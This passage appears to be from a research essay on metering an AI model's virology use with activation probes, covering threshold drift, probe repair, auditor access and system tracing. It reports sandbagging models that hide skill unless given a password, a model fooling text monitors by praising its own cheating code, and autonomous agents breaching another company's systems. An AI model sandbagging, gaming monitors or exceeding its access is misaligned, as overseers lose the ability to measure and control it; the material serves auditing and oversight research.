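A fee on metered use would most clearly favour components without a meter. The company could add an unmetered component without retraining its main model, and would save the whole fee on each question it moved there. A fee per flagged token would also favour shorter reasoning and designs that do more work per token, which ordinary running costs already encourage. A flat fee per request would remove most of that added incentive. But these experiments don't show that latent reasoning would give low readings on a probe fitted to the new design and tested on realistic requests.

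The fee would discourage designs that make a skill easier to read. Suppose a meter flags 6,000 of the laboratory company's 10,000 monthly virology requests on an ordinary model and 9,500 on a model trained to stay readable. At ten cents per flagged request, the company would pay $600 a month for the ordinary model and $950 for the readable one, before the cost of the extra training. Gated modules would face a similar problem. A charge for access would encourage the company to switch off the virology module when it wasn't needed, as intended, but it would also favour a model whose core already contained some virology knowledge.

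The keeper could change this by charging less for readable models. At six cents per use, the readable model would cost $570 a month in fees, $30 less than the ordinary one. That saving would hardly justify retraining a model for one laboratory. But a supplier with a thousand such customers could save them $30,000 a month in total, and might recover the training cost through its prices.

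## Telling hidden use from real reduction

In March the meter flags 9,000 of the laboratory company's 10,000 virology requests. In April the company switches to a new version of its model, and the meter flags only 5,400. The monthly fee falls 40%, from $900 to $540. If the lower count is an error, the fourth premise implies that the meter's keeper would not correct it in time. But the keeper must first find out whether it is an error, because the drop has at least five possible explanations.

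- Staff may be asking 6,000 virology questions instead of 10,000.
- The new model may have lost part of the skill, so that it no longer does competent virology on 4,000 of the 10,000 requests.
- All the model's scores may have fallen relative to the threshold, although virology requests still score higher than the others.
- The model may represent virology differently, so that the old probe separates it less well from other biology.
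- The company may have moved 4,000 of the requests to a component without a meter.

Use really falls when demand drops or the model loses the skill, but a shift in the scores or in the representation creates hidden use. When work moves elsewhere, the metered model uses less virology, but the whole system may use as much as before.

### Four checks on the April model

Skill tests measure how well the new model solves virology problems. They require a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance with better prompts, tools or a little fine-tuning. To re-set the threshold, the keeper runs stored ordinary biology requests that need no virology through the new model and moves the threshold until the meter flags the intended share of them, such as 1%. The keeper can also refit the probe and follow each request through every model and tool that handles it.

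The table shows what each check would find if it worked perfectly and only one explanation were true. The two middle columns give the number of April's virology requests that the corrected meter would flag.

| Explanation | Skill tests | After re-setting the threshold | After refitting the probe | Trace of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less demand | Same score | 5,400 | 5,400 | 6,000 virology requests in total |
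| Lost skill | Lower score | 5,400 | 5,400 | 10,000 requests, 4,000 of them with poor answers |
| All scores moved | Same score | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 requests, all on the metered model |
| Representation moved | Same score | About 5,400 | 9,000 | 10,000 requests, all on the metered model |
| Work done elsewhere | Same score | 5,400 | 5,400 | 6,000 requests on the metered model, 4,000 on another |

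A shift in all the scores also shifts the scores of stored benign requests, so those requests can reveal it. Suppose the meter used to flag 10 of 1,000 stored requests and the scores follow bell curves. After a shift large enough to cut the virology reading by 40%, the meter would probably flag none of them. If the keeper then lowered the threshold until the meter flagged ten again, the virology reading would return to 9,000. If only the virology scores had fallen, the meter would still flag ten stored requests, so the threshold would stay the same and the virology reading would stay low.

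Several combinations of results remain ambiguous. Less demand and work done elsewhere give the same results on the first three checks, so a keeper needs a reliable trace to tell them apart. If the skill tests are unchanged and a refitted probe flags 7,000 requests, the model may need less virology to reach its answers, or it may hold some of its virology in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If the model fails the skill tests but the refitted probe flags 9,000, the probe is probably detecting the topic of the question rather than use of the skill.

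Causes can also combine. Staff might ask 8,000 virology questions while a shift in scores cuts detection from 90% to 67.5%, which again gives 5,400 charges. Resetting the threshold to restore 90% detection would raise the count to 7,200. Half of the 3,600 missing charges would be due to the meter and half to lower demand.

No combination of scores shows what anyone intended. Training against a frozen probe can also lower all the scores together, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, so a reading that recovers after the probe is re-set could result from either training pressure or drift.

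### Repairing the threshold and the probe

It is easy to detect that scores have shifted. Shire and Kim counted how many stored benign prompts their probes flagged before and after a model update, across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. This count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly raised no alarm in 89% of the others. A check based on AUC detected 2% of the cases with such a change.

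Duan tested realignment, one of two candidate repairs that need no new labels. Realignment runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 test cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them.

Duan's standard for success was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.98 to 0.68 would have passed at 0.71. Most results were much better. Frozen probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan fitted the maps to mismatched pairs of prompts, they made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models'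 activations.

Shire and Kim found that realignment at a fixed threshold often left the false-positive rate wrong. A flexible map left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their cases, and a map that only rotates activations did so in 13. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the average rate to within 2% of its target in each of the nine cases for which they report it.

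Duan judged repairs only by how well the probes ranked inputs. In Shire and Kim's cases, the frozen probes still ranked inputs well, so realignment had little to repair. Anyone who realigns a probe would still need to check its threshold afterwards.

A meter with the correct false-positive rate can still catch less virology than before. After the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, the re-set probe caught 35% of harmful prompts on one dataset and 63% on another, down from 40% and 71%. The nine cases are also mostly updates that had raised the false-positive rate, and they exclude the later Mistral update that halved detection, which is the closest match to the April bill. Re-setting would probably have recovered most of that loss, since the probe's ranking had barely changed.

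The stored set must be large enough to set the probe's threshold accurately. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) re-set a frozen probe's threshold on 100 benign prompts, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. With so few prompts, chance alone typically moves the true rate about two percentage points from the target. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the typical error is about 0.3 points. In a separate test on a fine-tuned Llama model, the frozen probe's AUC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, while a classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.813. At its worst, the probe was hardly better than the word-based classifier, and re-setting the threshold would not change that.

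The stored set must also contain no examples of what the meter is supposed to detect. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the re-set probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. The keeper should therefore hold the set where the company cannot alter it.

Even a clean set of benign prompts can miss a loss of detection confined to one subject. Shire and Kim deliberately produced updates that weakened detection of a single category of harm. In three of these cases, neither the AUC nor the rate estimated from benign prompts flagged the loss, but a small private set of labelled harmful prompts did. They designed the private-set check after seeing the problem, and no one has tested it against a developer who knows the prompts. For a virology meter, the equivalent would be a few hundred virology requests that the developer has never seen.

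### When a failed skill test is misleading

Fine-tuning can stop a model from showing a skill long before it removes the representations behind it, so a lower score on virology problems is evidence, but not proof, that the model has lost the skill. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small model trained on English and French passages. When the researchers continued training on English alone, the model almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth training step, but its activations still distinguished coherent French from shuffled French words until some time after that step. If the researchers brought French back before the representations had changed, the model recovered the language immediately, whereas relearning was much slower later on.

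This pattern first appeared in models trained on an artificial grammar, where researchers could track each rule separately. Fine-tuning that left out half of the rules soon stopped the models from using them, but the internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps. The time needed to suppress a behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets how large each update is, while the time needed to lose the representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a third would make suppression take three times as long and representational loss nine times as long.

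Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation in the updates, which keeps accumulating even after the behaviour has settled. Their evidence comes mostly from small models. In two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, they found a similar separation only in limited cases involving code formatting.

If the laboratory company's model has stopped doing virology in this way, the lower April reading is correct for April. But the keeper would be wrong to record the skill as gone, because a later update could restore it within a few steps.

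A more serious error occurs when a model fails the test and still does good virology for its users. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see how well testers could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours looking for sandbagging. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception, but judged only one of the five models correctly.

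Prompting was an especially poor form of elicitation. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes improved the harmless models more than they improved one of the sandbaggers, which had learned to imitate a weaker model. The testers found nothing suspicious in that sandbagger's transcripts. The deception probes gave it higher scores, but the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the testers did not trust the probes enough to act on the result.

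Fine-tuning worked better. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored all the hidden performance in both sandbagging models. But it also raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, and the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. For one sandbagger, fine-tuning raised the score by about 35 points on a test where the password raised it by 13. The gain from fine-tuning can therefore overstate how much skill a model was hiding. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

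Relearning speed is better evidence if the keeper can compare it with the speed of a model that never learned the subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had supposedly unlearned a subject recovered it within 50 fine-tuning steps, while a model trained from the start on data that excluded the subject needed 350. Without the second figure, a keeper could not tell whether the knowledge had survived or the subject was just easy to learn.

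*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) uses reference models to test which checks can tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Kaleem taught some small language models the birth cities of fictional people, then trained them to stop giving the answers, with their lower layers frozen so that the facts had to remain there. Other models never learned those facts. The models' answers to questions barely separated the two groups (AUC 0.51 to 0.58), but probes and relearning speed did separate them.

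The checks gave conflicting results when Kaleem applied them to ordinary unlearning methods, which change the whole model or its middle layers. On a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, probes identified the right city 10% to 17% of the time after unlearning, about the same as for a model that had never learned the cities. Yet the models that had unlearned the cities relearned them much faster than the untaught model learned them. So a refitted probe that finds no virology is not enough to show that the skill is gone.

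Kaleem also found that models that had unlearned the facts gave the right city a far lower probability than models never trained on those facts. The training of the second group gave no reason to rank that city especially low. Using this difference as a sign requires a matching model without the knowledge, and few keepers would have a version of a commercial model retrained without virology for comparison.

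*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a test that needs no untaught model. The test gives a model a multiple-choice question and uses its activations to identify which option it recognises as correct. For one model trained to answer wrongly, the test identified the right option 85% of the time, compared with 30% on questions the model did not know. For a model trained to imitate a weaker one, it identified 63% of the concealed answers. After unlearning, recognition fell to the level of unknown questions. Kaleem's results are a reason for caution about that last finding, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge. Dingeto's method for flagging concealment also needs the model from before the change, and it can fail on a model trained to evade it.

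### Monitors kept out of training

The keeper might try to avoid these problems by reserving a second monitor. If the company never trained against it, low readings on both would seem to confirm a real reduction. A small 2026 experiment tested whether a monitor stays reliable just because nobody trains against it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that it could pass by writing in the expected answer. In each run they penalised the model according to the suspicion score of one monitor and kept the others aside. Four of the monitors were language models reading text, two based on a weaker model and two on a stronger one. The other two were probes. The researchers tracked both the average suspicion given to cheating answers and the separation between cheating and honest ones:

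separation = (average score of cheating answers − average score of honest answers) ÷ standard deviation

Training against one monitor sometimes weakened others. Penalties from a probe made the text monitors worse at separating cheating answers from honest ones, and penalties from the weaker text monitors did the same to the probes. The stronger text monitors were hard to fool, and training against them seemed to improve most of the others. In some runs, a monitor's suspicion scores for cheating answers fell but still separated them from honest ones. Whoever runs the monitor could fix this by setting a new threshold.

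In one run, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which fooled the weaker text monitors. One of the stronger monitors rated honest code as more suspicious, because the model praised that code in the same way, and the monitor's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. Anyone who checked only how many cheating answers this monitor caught would have missed the problem.

The experiment covered one starting model and one type of task in a few dozen runs, and the margins of error were wide. The probes were run on an unchanged copy of the original model as it processed the text, so their drop in performance came from changes in what the trained model wrote. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a reserve probe would work if the trained model's own activations changed. The result is still enough reason for a keeper to test a reserve monitor on labelled requests after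 each update, because two low readings are weak confirmation if the same change in the model could have caused both.

### Following work through the whole system

The first three checks examine only the metered model, so they cannot detect virology work done elsewhere, and ordinary software logs may miss it too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that standard tracing tools describe a run as a series of steps but do not fully capture details such as retrieved passages, the reasons for using a tool, and messages between AI agents. A log might show that the laboratory company's planning model called another program for two seconds, but not that it sent a virology question and received the answer.

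A more useful record would link each piece of work to whatever requested it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an existing web standard for recording where data came from could do this. The record would connect a result to the call that produced it, the call to the agent that made it, and the agent to the system and the person it was acting for. Whoever kept the record could see that an unmetered model had produced 4,000 virology answers and returned them to the metered one.

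Complete records become very large when a task involves dozens of calls and thousands of documents. One suggested compromise is to keep full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. For a virology meter, the system would have to recognise a high-risk request before deciding how much to record. If its classifier missed a virology request, the system would fail to meter it and would keep only a summary of it.

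Researchers can reconstruct some of these links afterwards. *AgentTrails* (2026) turns chronological logs into graphs of which steps depended on which, and reveals patterns that the raw logs do not show. But no benchmarks with known answers exist for judging such reconstructions, so a keeper could not estimate how many virology requests a trace was likely to miss. A trace also leaves out work done on any computer that the company doesn't connect to the recording system. If the laboratory's published work still depends on a lot of virology while the trace shows little, the keeper has reason to ask who or what is doing the virology.

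### Who needs access to what

Each check depends on different materials, and no single party is likely to hold them all.

| Check | What the keeper needs | What the keeper would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill tests with elicitation | Private virology problems and permission to fine-tune a copy of the model | A skill that the model does not show in ordinary tests |
| Re-setting the threshold | Stored benign requests and the new model's activations on them | A shift in all the scores |
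| Refitting the probe | Labelled requests, including harmless look-alikes, and the new model's activations | Virology that the model represents in a new way |
| Tracing the system | Records of every model, tool and message | Work done by unmetered components |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes who usually holds this evidence. A model's owner has its weights and training data. A company that deploys someone else's model has the logs, tool-use records and settings that connect the system's parts, but not the weights. An outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs. A supplier that runs the virology meter could therefore refit the probe but might not know about the laboratory's second model. A public agency would need cooperation from both companies. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to model internals, training data and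 internal test results is "currently highly limited".

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different kinds of access help an auditor. In one experiment, a simulated developer sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions could not detect the swaps (AUC about 0.50), no matter how many queries they made or how large a detector they used. Detection improved when they could also see the model's raw score, and improved again when they could see its hidden layers. The models were small classifiers with five input numbers, so the figures won't apply to a language model.

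In another experiment, the auditors tried to detect lies told by large language models. With 3,000 labelled conversations but no activations, they reached an AUC of 0.90. Adding the activations from one layer raised this to 0.98, and with that layer they reached 0.92 using only 100 conversations. Extra layers added little for most models. An agency might therefore need only narrow access to the company's activations, which would expose fewer trade secrets than the full weights.

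That access did not make up for training on the wrong labelled examples. The detectors' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and more data sometimes lowered it. A keeper who refitted a virology probe on textbook questions might likewise miss virology in the middle of a long laboratory task.

Outsiders often get less access than this, even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a breach in which autonomous OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Under similar terms, the keeper of a virology meter could not complete any of the four checks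 on the April model.

If the keeper has the new model's activations and its own labelled requests, it could probably detect and repair most accidental shifts within a billing period, since a re-set needs only one pass through about 1,000 stored requests. But both the re-set and the refit assume that the activations come from the model the company actually uses. If the company runs the checks on its own computers, the keeper also needs to have some requests rerun independently, as Hoque and colleagues recommend for token audits.
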